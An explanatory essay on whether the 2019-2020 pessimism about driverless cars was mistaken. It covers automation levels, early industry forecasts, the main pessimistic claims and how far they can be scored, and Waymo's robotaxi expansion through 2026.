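# Was the pessimism about driverless cars in 2019 and 2020 a forecasting error?

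## What driverless means and why 2020 was the promised year

A driverless car carries people or goods on public roads with nobody inside who could take over the driving. Between 2015 and 2017 carmakers, technology companies and much of the press expected such cars to become common around 2020. The cars did not become common, and in 2019 and 2020 opinion shifted sharply, from expecting them within months to expecting them to take decades. Since then companies have opened taxi services with no human driver in more than a dozen US cities and several cities abroad. Nobody can yet buy a car that drives itself everywhere, and no service covers a whole country.

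People have used "driverless" for very different machines, so whether the pessimists of 2019 and 2020 made a mistake depends a good deal on which of them they were pessimistic about.

### The levels of automation

*Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), first issued in 2014 by the engineers' association SAE International, sets out the usual scale. It sorts systems by who does each of two jobs. The first is the driving itself, which means steering, braking, accelerating, watching the road and reacting to it. The second is the fallback, which means responding when a part fails or the car reaches conditions it cannot handle. Level 0 is ordinary driving, and Levels 1 to 5 are the levels of automation.

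| Level | Who drives | Who handles the fallback | Where it works | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The human; the system either steers or controls speed | The human | Limited conditions | Cruise control that keeps its distance from the car ahead |
| 2 | The system steers and controls speed; the human watches the road | The human | Limited conditions | Lane and distance keeping on a highway |
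| 3 | The system | The human, on request | Limited conditions | A feature that takes over in freeway traffic jams |
| 4 | The system | The system | Limited conditions | A taxi that stays inside one part of a city |
| 5 | The system | The system | Wherever a competent human could drive | A car with no limits on place, hour or weather |

Level 3 is awkward because the human may look away from the road but must be ready to take over when an alert sounds, and the system need only keep driving for several seconds after that. A Level 4 car doesn't depend on a human to take over. If a sensor fails, or the car reaches the limits of the conditions it was designed for, it brings itself to a safe stop. In an example from SAE International, the owner of a car with a Level 4 highway feature is asleep when the highway ends, and the car stops safely on its own.

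A Level 4 car does all this only in certain places, at certain speeds and in certain weather. A Level 5 car can do it anywhere in its region of the world, in any conditions that a typically skilled human could manage. It may still pull over and wait in a white-out or on a flooded road, as a sensible person would.

The level number is therefore a poor gauge of progress. Shuttles that run on enclosed courses at airports have been Level 4 for decades, as SAE International points out, because physical barriers keep everything else out of their way. A taxi that can handle a busy downtown is also Level 4, and so would be a fleet that covered every American city but stayed parked in snowstorms. Most of the difficulty lies in getting from the airport shuttle to that fleet, but the level stays the same because only the conditions in which the vehicles can drive change.

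### Operating conditions, safety drivers and remote help

Engineers design each system for particular places, roads, speeds and weather, which they call its operational design domain. One of SAE International's examples is a vehicle that drives only inside a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. Manufacturers may set narrow limits because the technology is weak or for business reasons, such as expected revenue or caution about risk. Outsiders cannot tell which from the limits alone.

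A safety driver is an employee who sits in the car during testing or early service, ready to take control. A disengagement is a moment in testing when the system hands control to the safety driver or the driver takes it, as when the driver brakes for a cyclist the software has missed. *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, a section of the California Code of Regulations, required companies to record a handover only if the technology had failed or safety required it, so a driver who took the wheel to go and get lunch did not count. Somebody has to judge what safety required, so the numbers are less exact than they look.

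Remote assistance means that staff at a distance give a car information or suggest a path without steering it. In one of SAE International's examples, a car stops for an object in its lane, and a remote worker looks through its cameras, sees an empty bag, and clears the car to drive over it. SAE International does not count remote driving, in which a distant human brakes and steers in real time, as automation. Steven Shladover, an engineer who has researched automated driving for decades, wrote in Scientific American's *‘Self-Driving’ Cars Begin to Emerge from a Cloud of Hype* that virtually every developer of cars without a human driver on board expects to rely on remote staff. People dispute how much that should count against calling the cars "driverless".

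A robotaxi is a self-driving taxi hailed by app. It becomes a driverless service once nobody in the car can take over, even if staff still advise it remotely. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the state requires 50,000 miles of testing with a safety driver and then another 50,000 without one before a company can apply to run ordinary-sized cars commercially.

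### Google's project and the first dates

Much of the expectation for 2020 goes back to Google's self-driving car project, which began in 2009. Chris Urmson led its technical development from the start and was head of the whole project by 2015. He had been technical director of the team that won a 2007 robot-car contest held by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In *Testimony of Dr. Chris Urmson*, Urmson (2016) told a Senate committee how the project's aim had changed. From 2011 to 2013 the team worked on highway driving. Employees drove a modified Toyota or Lexus to the freeway, switched the system on and monitored it until their exit. The team found that people do not reliably return to the task of driving after a car encourages them to relax. Urmson also cited a Virginia Tech study in which people in partially self-driving cars took up to 17 seconds to respond to an alert and take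 control. At 65 miles per hour a car covers nearly 500 meters in that time.

In 2013 Google decided to skip the stage at which human and machine share the driving, and in 2014 it announced a prototype that would need no human intervention at any point in a trip. Carmakers could sell driver aids one at a time and improve them as they went, but Google's goal left it no partly automated product to sell along the way. Urmson called the goal "Level 4", but he was using a different scale, set in 2013 by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. Level 4 was the highest level on that scale, and it did not distinguish a car that drives itself in one town from a car that drives itself anywhere. Much of the discussion in those years also failed to make that distinction.

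At the TED conference in March 2015, Urmson said that his 11-year-old son was due to take a driving test in four and a half years, and that the team was committed to making sure that didn't happen. BBC's *TED 2015* (2015) reported this as a plan for the technology to be standard on the roads within five years. Google's *Q&A with Chris Urmson, Head of the Self-Driving Car Project* (2015) repeated the line about the license that July. The remark was as much a joke as a forecast, but it implied that by around the turn of 2020 cars would drive well enough that a teenager would not need to learn.

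Urmson was more careful a year later in front of the senators. He said Google would like to try more cities and run pilot programs, and would bring the technology into the world "if the technology develops as we hope". The fleet had driven 1.4 million miles in autonomous mode, with 17 minor crashes. All 56 of its vehicles still carried a safety driver.

### A taxi in one district or a car for everyone

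The boldest promises came from Elon Musk, head of the electric carmaker Tesla, and concerned cars that customers would own. In December 2015 he told Fortune that Tesla was about two years from a car that could drive itself in any condition and on any road, which is Level 5 in SAE's terms (Korosec, 2015, *Elon Musk Says Tesla Vehicles Will Drive Themselves in Two Years*). That October he had put the wait at three years (Electrek, 2015). Musk argued that whether predictions drift closer or further away is a rough measure of how fast AI is progressing.

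Tesla then announced that one of its cars would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, but the drive did not happen. In September 2017, twenty-one months after his two-year promise, Musk said that people were two years away from "sleeping in our cars" (Fortune, 2017), so by his own estimates the technology was no closer. According to Brown's *How Elon Musk, Waymo, and Uber All Over-Promised on Autonomous Driving*, Musk conceded in 2018 that a general solution that works well everywhere was extremely difficult.

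Ford promised something much smaller. Ford's *Looking Further* set 2021 as the year for a fully autonomous vehicle, with no steering wheel or pedals, to operate commercially in a ride-hailing or ride-sharing service within geo-fenced areas (areas with a digital boundary that the car does not cross). Ford labelled it SAE Level 4. The Christian Science Monitor's *Look ma, no hands* reported that Mark Fields, then Ford's chief executive, presented the plan in August 2016 and expected private buyers to wait until later in the decade. General Motors's promise was less definite. Kyle Vogt, who ran its self-driving subsidiary Cruise, announced in September 2017 that the company had built the first mass-producible car designed to operate without a driver. His claim was about the hardware, and he acknowledged that the software and the law were not yet ready.

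A company running driverless taxis in one district can choose its streets, map them in advance, and keep its fleet off the road in bad weather, but the buyer of a private car wants to make long trips in winter. Cost is also a bigger obstacle for private cars. One robotics founder whom Brown interviewed in 2018 put the price of building an autonomous car at between $500,000 and $1 million, while Tesla was promising full autonomy across a range that started at $35,000. Shladover explains in Scientific American that a fleet vehicle can earn money all day, whereas most private cars run for an hour or two, and that a fleet's owner can maintain delicate sensors and supply remote help. A company could therefore succeed with driverless taxis and still be far from producing a driverless private car.

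The smaller promise partly came true before 2020. In December 2018 Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving project, began charging for robotaxi rides in about 100 square miles of the Phoenix area. Jalopnik's *2018 Was a Hard Reality Check For Autonomous Cars* (2018) counted it among the few projects to start on schedule. The cars still had safety drivers, so the service was not driverless.

### Ten million cars

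The figure that stuck in the public mind came from Business Insider, which forecast in the middle of the decade that 10 million self-driving cars would be on the road by 2020. The Drive's *Study Claims 10 Million Self-Driving Cars Will Be on the Road* pointed out that Business Insider had counted any car that could accelerate, brake and steer "with limited or no driver interaction". That definition included cars with the driver aids that Tesla, Mercedes-Benz and Infiniti were already selling, which are Level 2 on the SAE scale. Under the forecast, cars able to manage a whole journey would not appear until 2019, and even those would have a human behind the wheel, if only for legal reasons. Truly driverless cars would not arrive in numbers until well after 2020.

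Business Insider's projected growth rate also suggests that its forecast included cars that were not fully driverless. Growth of 134 percent a year over five years implies a starting fleet of roughly 140,000 cars, while Google, which had one of the best-known driverless programs in the world, had 56.

The forecast of 10 million self-driving cars on the road by 2020 spread without its definition of "self-driving." The World Economic Forum (2017) repeated it that way in February 2017, and Stanford Magazine's *In Two Years, There Could Be 10 Million Self-Driving Cars* repeated it with two years to go. SAE International advises against the term "self-driving" because people use it for a car with no driver present, for a car whose user is not driving, and for a car that automates any part of the driving. The forecast used the loosest of these meanings, and many readers must have assumed the strictest.

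More cautious forecasts were available in 2016. Business Insider's *Self-Driving Cars Will Really Take Off In 5 Years* reported an estimate by the market research firm Frost & Sullivan that about 180,000 self-driving cars would ship worldwide by 2020. IHS Automotive, another research firm, predicted nearly 21 million on the roads by 2035, and Fortune (2016) described even that as much higher than earlier estimates. These forecasts also used different definitions, so their totals are not directly comparable.

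Shladover later wrote that virtually every major carmaker and technology company had predicted widespread deployment by 2020. That simplifies slightly, since Ford had named 2021 and a fleet confined to a set area, but it is a fair account of the mood. By 2018, however, the heads of Waymo, General Motors, Ford and the start-up Aurora were saying in public that the rollout would be gradual and would begin in tightly restricted places. In March of that year, an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Arizona. By December, Jalopnik was writing that self-driving cars would not be viable "on a massive scale for decades".

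People had good reason to lower their expectations, but how far to lower them was a separate question. Musk's missed date for a car that could drive itself anywhere was weaker evidence than it seemed about a taxi that only had to drive itself around the suburbs of Phoenix. When the promises failed, did people lower their expectations too far?

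## What the pessimists of 2019 and 2020 predicted

Whether the pessimists of 2019 and 2020 lowered their expectations too far depends on what they predicted, and their predictions differed considerably. Some thought the first real driverless taxi service was years away. Others thought a first service might come fairly soon, but that driverless cars would take decades to reach most people. Many said only that the problem was harder than it had looked.

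### What turned opinion

In March 2018, an Uber test car with a safety driver aboard killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she walked her bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. Piper (2020), in *It's 2020. Where are our self-driving cars?*, summarized in Vox the findings of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator. The car's sensors detected Herzberg six seconds before the impact. The software was designed on the assumption that pedestrians cross only at crosswalks, and while it could not determine whether the object ahead was a bicycle, it kept no record of how the object was moving. Uber had also programmed the car to wait one second after detecting a hazard before braking, because false alarms had been such a problem.

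Piper called these failures avoidable, and they were specific to Uber. But the crash also made people ask what any company could prove about safety. Human drivers have a fatal accident about once every 100 million miles, and Waymo, which had driven farther than any other company, had only just reached 20 million. Human drivers would average about 0.2 fatal accidents over that distance, so the absence of fatal accidents in Waymo's record proved very little about its safety.

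Companies also missed their own deadlines. Waymo said in 2017 that it would give riders a driverless service within "months", according to a business blog (Low, 2019). The Economist, in an article the Star Tribune ran as *So where are all those driverless cars?* (2019), called the Phoenix service that followed "a damp squib" because it covered only part of the city, took only approved riders and kept safety drivers at the wheel. General Motors said in 2018 that it would launch a fleet without steering wheels or pedals in 2019, then changed its mind in June 2019. Its subsidiary Cruise put off the taxi service it had planned for that year. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in his May 2019 blog post *AGI Has Been Delayed*, quoted The Ringer on Musk's latest promise, made to investors a month earlier, that a million Teslas would be on the road the next year that needed nobody to pay attention. Brooks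 predicted that no Tesla taxis would be running without a safety driver at the end of 2020.

Jim Hackett, then Ford's chief executive, admitted in 2019 that the industry had "overestimated the arrival of autonomous vehicles". That September, Morgan Stanley cut its valuation of Waymo from $175 billion to $105 billion. Its analyst Brian Nowak wrote that the bank had underestimated how long safety drivers would stay in the cars, according to Bloomberg News' *Waymo valuation slashed on autonomous vehicle tech delays* (2019).

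As the pandemic spread in March 2020, Argo, Aurora, Cruise, Pony and Waymo suspended all testing and operations that involved a human driver, IEEE Spectrum reported. Cruise laid off nearly 8 percent of its staff in May, according to *Self-driving car companies hit the pandemic speed bump* (Vanian, 2020). In December Uber handed its self-driving unit to Aurora after reportedly losing hundreds of millions of dollars on it. Streetsblog's *Was 2020 The Year Driverless Cars Became Inevitable?* (2020) cited an old forecast of 10 million fully self-driving cars by the end of that year and put the actual number at zero.

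In early 2020, Waymo was providing 1,000 to 2,000 rides a week in Arizona, and 5 to 10 percent of them had no backup driver in the car, according to *Autonomous Vehicles, Mobility, and Employment Policy* (Leonard, Mindell and Stayton, 2020), a research brief for an MIT task force on the future of work. That is between 50 and 200 driverless rides a week.

Uber's crash and Waymo's missed date were some evidence of how well the software drove. The pandemic shut down testing because two people should not share a car. This delayed the companies and cost them money, but it was not evidence about the software. Someone who grew more pessimistic between February and April 2020 had good reason to expect a later launch, but hardly any new reason to think the technical problem was harder than expected.

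### Claim A: the first driverless service is years away

The pessimists made four kinds of claims. Claim A was that the first public driverless service was still years away. Streetsblog reported that by late April 2020 industry insiders were saying the downturn and the lost testing could delay the commercial debut by four to six years. A New York Times piece from the pandemic, excerpted on the portfolio site of its illustrator, Ortega, described the ubiquitous driverless car as "further away than ever". Piper also wrote about delay, but thought the cars were "closer than they were a year ago".

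Piper's own forecast was cautious, so it was hard to test. Piper wrote that driverless cars might arrive later in 2020 in limited settings, or companies might push their deadlines back another three or four years, and that the real date was "anyone's guess". Piper also explained why outsiders struggled to make better forecasts. Companies had an incentive to publish optimistic estimates and an equally strong incentive not to launch, since killing somebody would probably end their business. They also publicized their progress and kept their mishaps to themselves.

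Chris Urmson, who by 2019 had left Google and was running Aurora, gave more definite dates. In a June 2019 interview with Slate, excerpted in Slashdot's *How Close Are We to Self-Driving Cars, Really?*, he said he expected a small-scale deployment of a few hundred or a few thousand vehicles within five years. He expected Americans to start seeing robot cars in a handful of cities and towns in about five to 10 years. Most people would not call that pessimism now, but it was less optimistic than his hope in 2015 that his son would never need a driver's license.

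Some writers were pessimistic about when driverless cars would arrive but optimistic about the technology. Cringely (2019), in *Self-driving cars won't happen this year no matter what Elon says*, predicted in March 2019 that self-driving cars would not reach the retail market in any form that year, and probably not "for years to come". Yet Cringely thought engineers had had the technology "pretty much whipped for the past decade", so the headline was not a judgment against AI.

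The most pessimistic version of claim A came in June 2021, when the investment research firm Hedgeye, summarizing a Wall Street Journal article in its *NewsWire* (2021), wrote that the first fully self-driving car could be decades away, if it ever came. If Waymo's cars in Arizona counted as fully self-driving, the first one had already been carrying passengers for more than a year. If "fully" meant able to drive anywhere, the prediction belongs with the next claim.

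### Claim B: wide availability is decades away

Claim B allows for a first service but denies that most people will have one soon. Its most quoted authority was again Urmson. The Ringer reported in May 2019 that he now expected driverless cars to join the roads slowly "over the next 30 to 50 years". Slate reported the figure in June as the time until the cars were "everywhere", and The Economist repeated it in October. Urmson had used the figure in an April interview with The Verge, but there he first forecast small-scale deployments within five years, and the 30 to 50 years were for phasing the cars in after that. In March he had spoken to SAE International's magazine of tens of thousands of vehicles on the road over five years.

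A reader posted these quotations under Brooks's article, and the two of them argued about what the quotations meant. Brooks had taken the figure to mean that a Level 5 car was 30 to 50 years off. He reasoned that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with human-level abilities across the board, must be even further off, because driving was surely easier. He told the reader that any early deployments would be confined to limited places and so would not be evidence about Level 5. That is fair, but none of the quoted passages mentions Level 5, and Urmson was describing how long a working technology takes to spread. Replacing a country's cars takes decades even when the new ones work perfectly. Brooks's argument about AGI depends on when a Level 5 car could first be built, and Urmson did not give a date for that.

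Leonard and colleagues made the most careful version of claim B in July 2020. They wrote that widespread deployment of cars without a safety driver on board would take "at least a decade", and longer in rural areas and places with hard winters. This is a no-earlier-than forecast, a prediction that something will not happen before a given time, here about 2030. It is consistent with deployment in 2031 or in 2070. They reasoned mostly from differences between places. Driverless cars of that period depended on detailed maps, which are expensive to make and have to be kept up to date, and their sensors worked best in sunshine. A quiet side street differs from a 45-mile-an-hour road with unprotected turns, so success in one neighborhood does not mean that the next one will follow quickly. They considered Waymo's success in Chandler, Arizona, a notable achievement that might take a long time to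 repeat somewhere with worse weather. They added that most predictions put Level 5 beyond 2040 or ruled it out entirely.

Steven Shladover's article in Scientific American is often grouped with these predictions, but it dates from 2021, after the worst of the pessimism had passed. Shladover wrote that "at the pace they are now going" companies would need decades to reach anything approaching nationwide deployment. He thought limited driverless taxi services could appear during the 2020s, and he expected trucks on quiet highways and small delivery vehicles to do better, because dense city streets are the hardest places to drive. His forecast was conditional on the pace of 2021, so faster progress later would not strictly refute it.

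Others were blunter and less specific. *There's No Such Thing as Self-Driving Cars, Not Yet Anyway* (2020), an article on the car site AutoGuide, called a fully autonomous future unlikely "in our lifetimes". The chief executive of Volkswagen said that fully self-driving cars might "never happen", which Piper thought overly harsh. Some insiders had hardly changed their minds. Austin Russell, who ran the sensor company Luminar, told Vanian in May 2020 that the old timelines had been wrong, but he still expected dealers to be selling several brands of self-driving car by 2025.

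### Claim C: current methods cannot finish the job

Claim C is about the reason for the delay. In July 2019 the New York Times published *Despite High Hopes, Self-Driving Cars Are ‘Way in the Future’*. The summary under the headline cited the cars' trouble anticipating what other drivers and pedestrians would do. The Eno Center for Transportation's op-ed *It Turns Out, Humans Are Pretty Smart* (2020) called driving harder than people had thought and "even harder to teach to a machine".

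The Economist made the fullest case for pessimism. Most people learn to drive in a few dozen hours and can then adapt to Bangkok at rush hour or a gravel track in Greece, while Waymo's cars had practiced for more than 10 million miles and still fell short on the easy streets of Phoenix. It argued that a system that learns only from past examples handles unfamiliar situations badly. Its example was a light aircraft that landed on a busy road in Washington state in August 2019, where human drivers worked out what to do and nobody was hurt. Engineers call such situations edge cases, and milder ones are common in driving. Some firms, especially in China, thought it might be easier to rebuild cities around the cars.

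Piper described the same difficulty as a shortage of data. Ideally a company would train its system on billions of hours of real driving, but collecting that much is expensive, and the events that matter most, such as debris on the road or a crash ahead, are rare even in a very large collection. Companies drove more miles, simulated others and staged rare situations. Leonard and colleagues added that learning to recognize objects does not teach a system to interpret a hand wave from another driver.

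How bad the problem looked also depended on the company. Brooks, arguing that nobody's cars were really autonomous, cited The Ringer's report that Uber was missing its target of one safety-driver intervention every 13 miles. Waymo reported 0.09 disengagements per 1,000 miles in California in 2018, or one in about 11,000 miles. The two numbers do not measure quite the same thing, since California did not count every handover, but the difference is far too large for that alone to explain.

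Most of these writers claimed that the remaining errors were hard and would take longer than expected to remove. Very few made the stronger claim that the methods of the day could never do the job. The Economist came closest, remarking that researchers had so far failed to make computers learn as quickly and flexibly as people do. Piper thought the companies were slowly getting closer. Even Brooks was "not so sure" when a reader suggested that full autonomy would need something close to AGI. He expected autonomous cars to come through changes to roads and to the way people use them, and thought those changes would take a long time. If a company kept reducing its errors with the same methods, that would refute the stronger claim but not the weaker one.

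### Claim D: it will not pay

A driverless taxi that worked could still lose money on every ride. Leonard and colleagues cited a case study by Nunes and Hernandez of a projected robotaxi service in San Francisco. In that study, the cost of remote staff, licensing, insurance and maintenance would make it hard for the taxis to compete with owning a car, even without counting the vehicles' expensive equipment. Leonard and colleagues noted that researchers who modeled the spread of the technology sometimes underestimated its current cost by almost a factor of ten, and that it was unclear how many cars one remote worker could oversee. They compared the cars to military drones, which took more than seven decades to find niche uses, partly because piloted aircraft also kept improving.

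The other evidence came from companies in trouble. Stefan Seltz-Axmacher, who ran the self-driving truck company Starsky Robotics, blamed its collapse in part on "exponential increases" in the cost of improving its AI. For Starsky, claims C and D were almost the same, because progress was possible but each further step cost more than the last. The New York Times piece in Ortega's portfolio warned that the technology could bankrupt all but the richest companies that tried it, which does not rule out success for the richest.

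Morgan Stanley's cut in its valuation of Waymo, to $105 billion, is the only prediction in this section with a precise number. It is less informative than it looks, because the valuation combines the chance, date and size of Waymo's success, and nobody outside the bank can separate them. The bank expected Waymo to keep paying safety drivers and losing money for longer than it had before, and its delivery business to develop more slowly. But Nowak remained optimistic about the long-term profits, and $105 billion is a high valuation for a business with about a thousand users in the suburbs of Phoenix.

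### How much of this could anyone score?

A forecast can be scored if it describes an event clearly enough for a stranger to recognize it and gives a deadline. The table shows which of the main statements above meet both conditions.

| Claim | Who and when | What they said | Period given | Can it be scored? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Cringely, March 2019 | No self-driving cars on the retail market this year | 2019 | Yes |
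| A | Urmson in Slate, June 2019 | Robot cars in a handful of cities | 5 to 10 years | Yes |
| A | Piper, 2020 | Perhaps this year, perhaps three or four more | 2020 to about 2024 | Only after a ruling |
| A | Industry insiders, April 2020 | Commercial debut delayed | 4 to 6 years | Only after a ruling |
| A | New York Times, during the pandemic | "Further away than ever" | None | No |
| A | Wall Street Journal via Hedgeye, June 2021 | First car could be decades away, if ever | "Decades" | No |
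| B | Urmson in The Verge, April 2019 | Phased in gradually | 30 to 50 years | Only after a ruling |
| B | Leonard and colleagues, July 2020 | Widespread deployment | At least 10 years | Only after a ruling |
| B | AutoGuide, August 2020 | Unlikely "in our lifetimes" | None | No |
| B | Volkswagen's chief executive, 2020 | Might "never happen" | None | No |
| B | Shladover, 2021 | Anything approaching nationwide deployment | "Decades" | No |
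| C | New York Times, July 2019 | Cars struggle to anticipate other people | None | No |
| C | The Economist, October 2019 | Machine learning is brittle; full autonomy "not imminent" | None | No |
| C | Eno Center for Transportation, 2020 | Driving is very hard to teach to a machine | None | No |
| D | Morgan Stanley, September 2019 | Waymo is worth $105 billion, not $175 billion | None | No |
| D | Leonard and colleagues, July 2020 | Robotaxis may struggle to match the cost of owning a car | None | No |
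| D | New York Times, during the pandemic | Could bankrupt all but the richest companies | None | No |

None of the 17 statements includes a probability. Only two can be scored as they stand, and one of those, Cringely's, is about private cars in a single year. Four more give a period but can be scored only after someone settles a detail that the forecaster left open. For instance, the insiders' delay of four to six years has no starting date, and Leonard and colleagues did not say how many cities would make a deployment widespread. The other 11 cannot be scored at all. Shladover's "decades" presumably means at least two, which would make his forecast due around 2041, but he did not say how much coverage counts as approaching nationwide.

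Most of the famous pessimistic claims are too vague to confirm or refute, because they lack dates. People who say the pessimists were right or wrong have usually supplied the dates themselves. The vagueness doesn't prove the pessimists wrong, and several accurately described the situation at the time.

### Forecasts with numbers attached

The Wharton School at the University of Pennsylvania ran a forecasting tournament with the company Good Judgment from July 2017 to August 2018, which drew nearly 1,600 people. Kapoor, MacDuffie and Wilde (2018), in *Good Judgment “Disruptions from Vehicle Innovations” Challenge*, found that opinion was already turning toward pessimism. The crowd began optimistic on six of the eight questions about autonomous vehicles, and on five of those six it moved toward pessimism before the question closed.

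One of the eight shows how much depends on the resolution criteria, the rules that decide whether a forecast came true. In Good Judgment Open's *Before 1 July 2018, will Waymo launch a driverless transportation service* (2017), the crowd's final forecast gave a 15 percent chance to a service "open to the public". The organizers closed the question as "yes" in March 2018 because of Waymo's Early Rider program, which was for selected users. They had ruled the previous December that the program did not yet qualify. Their rules allowed such a program to count, and allowed an employee to ride in the car as long as nobody sat in the driver's seat. Many of the people who said "no" had probably forecast Waymo's progress well but misjudged the rules.

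Later questions on Good Judgment Open were stricter. *Before 1 January 2021, will Cruise Automation launch a commercial ride-hailing service* (2020) excluded services with backup drivers in the vehicles and services on a fixed route. The Waymo service that the organizers had accepted in 2018 would not have counted under these rules if an employee was in the car as a backup.

The forecasting site Metaculus has figures from before and during the turn to pessimism. Early in 2016, its users gave a 35 percent chance to the event in *Fully autonomous self-driving cars by 2018?* (zavaindar, 2015), which did not happen. *In what year will half of new cars sold in the US be fully autonomous* (Anthony, 2017) took forecasts until January 1, 2020, and the estimate stands at December 2031. This is much sooner than Urmson's 30 to 50 years, but he was forecasting self-driving cars "everywhere", which is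 more than half of new sales. *When will these degrees of self-driving car autonomy be developed* (Metaculus, 2020) opened in March 2020, the month the test fleets stopped. It has a separate forecast for each SAE level, which avoids the ambiguity of "self-driving".

Predictions from academic models varied at least as widely. Emmanouil Chaniotakis of University College London and two colleagues in Munich reviewed the studies they could find on shared autonomous vehicles. One study projected that these vehicles would drive 20 percent of all miles in 2040, and another projected 70 percent by 2035. IEEE Spectrum, which reported the review in its May 2020 issue, called the predictions "all over the map".

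The public's expectations are better documented than the experts'. *When will most cars be able to drive fully automatically?* reports 15 online surveys, run between June 2014 and January 2019, in which 18,970 people in 128 countries estimated when most cars in their own country would be able to drive fully automatically. In the surveys from 2014 to 2016, 15 to 22 percent of respondents expected this by 2020, compared with 3 to 5 percent in the 2018 surveys. The median answer over the whole period was 2030, about the earliest date at which Leonard and colleagues thought driverless cars could be widespread.

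## What driverless services have done since 2020

In October 2020, three months after Leonard and colleagues predicted that widespread deployment was at least a decade away, Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix. Earlier that year it had given at most about 200 driverless rides a week, all to approved riders, but from October anyone in the area could download the app and ride. Because Waymo is the largest American operator, most of the later evidence comes from its record.

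### From one suburb to 15 metropolitan areas

The service grew slowly at first. Waymo's cars did not finish their first million driverless miles until January 2023, more than two years later. Waymo's *First Million Rider-Only Miles* (2023) compares that distance to 80 years of driving by an average American. Waymo had started operating in San Francisco in 2021, but it admitted riders a few at a time. The Washington Times (2024) reported that more than 300,000 people had asked to use the service there by June 2024, when Waymo opened it to everyone. Waymo opened its Los Angeles service to everyone in November 2024, shortly before Cruise, once its main American rival, left the business. Austin and Atlanta followed in 2025, with riders hailing Waymo's cars through Uber.

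Waymo expanded faster in 2026. Miami became its sixth area in January. On February 24 Waymo began public rides in Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando, its first opening in several cities at once, according to Waymo's *Ready to Ride* (2026). Nashville followed in April, Denver, San Diego and Tampa on September 1, and Las Vegas on September 14. Waymo took more than five years to open its first six areas and less than seven months to open the next nine.

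"Open" can mean several things, because Waymo starts each city in stages. Employees ride first, then people Waymo invites from a waiting list, and finally anyone with the app. In Dallas the invitation stage lasted from February until August 4, and Waymo said nearly 150,000 people rode during it. Houston opened to everyone on August 20. The process took six weeks in San Diego and Tampa, which opened to everyone on October 14, the same day as San Antonio, according to Waymo. It had taken about three years in San Francisco.

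### Why counts of cities run from 13 to 16

Reports from the autumn of 2026 give different totals for the areas Waymo serves, mostly because they count differently. For example, some treat San José as part of the San Francisco area and others as a separate city. Herger's *4 Million Trips Per Month* (2026), published on September 1, gives totals of 13, 14 and 15. Las Vegas opened two weeks later. 商傳媒's *Waymo自駕計程車駛入拉斯維加斯 成美國第15座營運城市* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, counts it as the 15th city, while Herger's *Waymo Launches Robotaxi Service in Las Vegas* (2026) counts it as the 16th metropolitan area.

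The other reason is the waiting list. In mid-November Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, counted 15 metropolitan areas, while Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, counted 13. The lower figure probably leaves out Denver and Las Vegas, which were still admitting people gradually. Denver started with selected riders, according to Prentzel (2026), *Waymo will offer public rides in Denver starting Tuesday*. Herger described the Las Vegas cars as available to the general public in September, but Waymo said on October 21 that it was still adding riders there before opening to everyone.

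The table uses the count of 15. The Las Vegas area figure comes from Waymo. Bloomberg compiled the other area figures and all the fleet figures, and Herger reproduced them on September 1.

| Area | Who can ride | Cars | Square miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco Bay Area | Anyone, since June 2024 | More than 1,200 | More than 330 |
| Los Angeles | Anyone, since November 2024 | More than 900 | More than 120 |
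| Phoenix | Anyone, since October 2020 | More than 500 | 350 |
| Austin | Uber customers, since 2025 | More than 300 | 150 |
| Atlanta | Uber customers, since 2025 | More than 200 | More than 100 |
| Miami | Anyone, since April 2026 | More than 200 | 100 |
| Nashville | Public rides since April 2026 | More than 100 | 60 |
| Dallas | Anyone, since August 2026 | 100 | 50 |
| Orlando | Anyone, since April 2026 | More than 50 | 60 |
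| Houston | Anyone, since August 2026 | More than 50 | 50 |
| San Antonio | Anyone, since October 2026 | Dozens | More than 60 |
| San Diego | Anyone, since October 2026 | Dozens | 50 |
| Tampa | Anyone, since October 2026 | Dozens | 50 |
| Denver | Selected riders, since September 2026 | Dozens | 60 |
| Las Vegas | Invited riders, since September 2026 | Not published | 24 |

Waymo announced on October 27 that it was adding nearly 250 square miles across five of these areas. The new total is almost 1,900 square miles, or about 0.05% of US land area.

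The number of cities also makes the service look more evenly spread than it is. San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix have more than two thirds of the cars, and several of the newest areas have a few dozen each. Waymo's few dozen cars in Tampa can provide only a small share of trips in a metropolitan area of over three million people.

### Cars, rides and miles

Bloomberg's figures add up to a fleet of at least 3,800 cars at the start of September, and 商傳媒 reported more than 4,000 two weeks later. Google's project had 56 test cars in 2016.

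Waymo was providing more than 250,000 rides a week in April 2025, according to *Waymo's robotaxi expansion accelerates with 3 new cities* (2025). It passed 400,000 by February 2026. In November the company put the figure at "more than half a million", according to *What California regulators want from Waymo* (Nusca, 2026). Roughly 357,000 of those rides were in California, based on the September figure in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

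In late 2025, Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, told a TechCrunch conference to expect a million trips a week by the end of 2026. Her forecast had a number and a deadline, unlike most of the pessimistic ones from 2019 and 2020. With about six weeks left, Waymo's published figure was "more than half a million". The true figure could have been a good deal higher, but Waymo would have had good reason to announce it if it were close to a million.

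Herger estimated a much higher total of about 4 million rides a month, or more than 900,000 a week. He started from 1.4 million monthly rides in the San Francisco Bay Area and scaled up by the size of the national fleet. But Hubbard reported only about 1.5 million rides in September for all of California, including Los Angeles, so the 1.4 million looks like a statewide figure. The method also assumes that a car in Tampa is as busy as one in San Francisco, which is unlikely because service in Tampa opened the same day.

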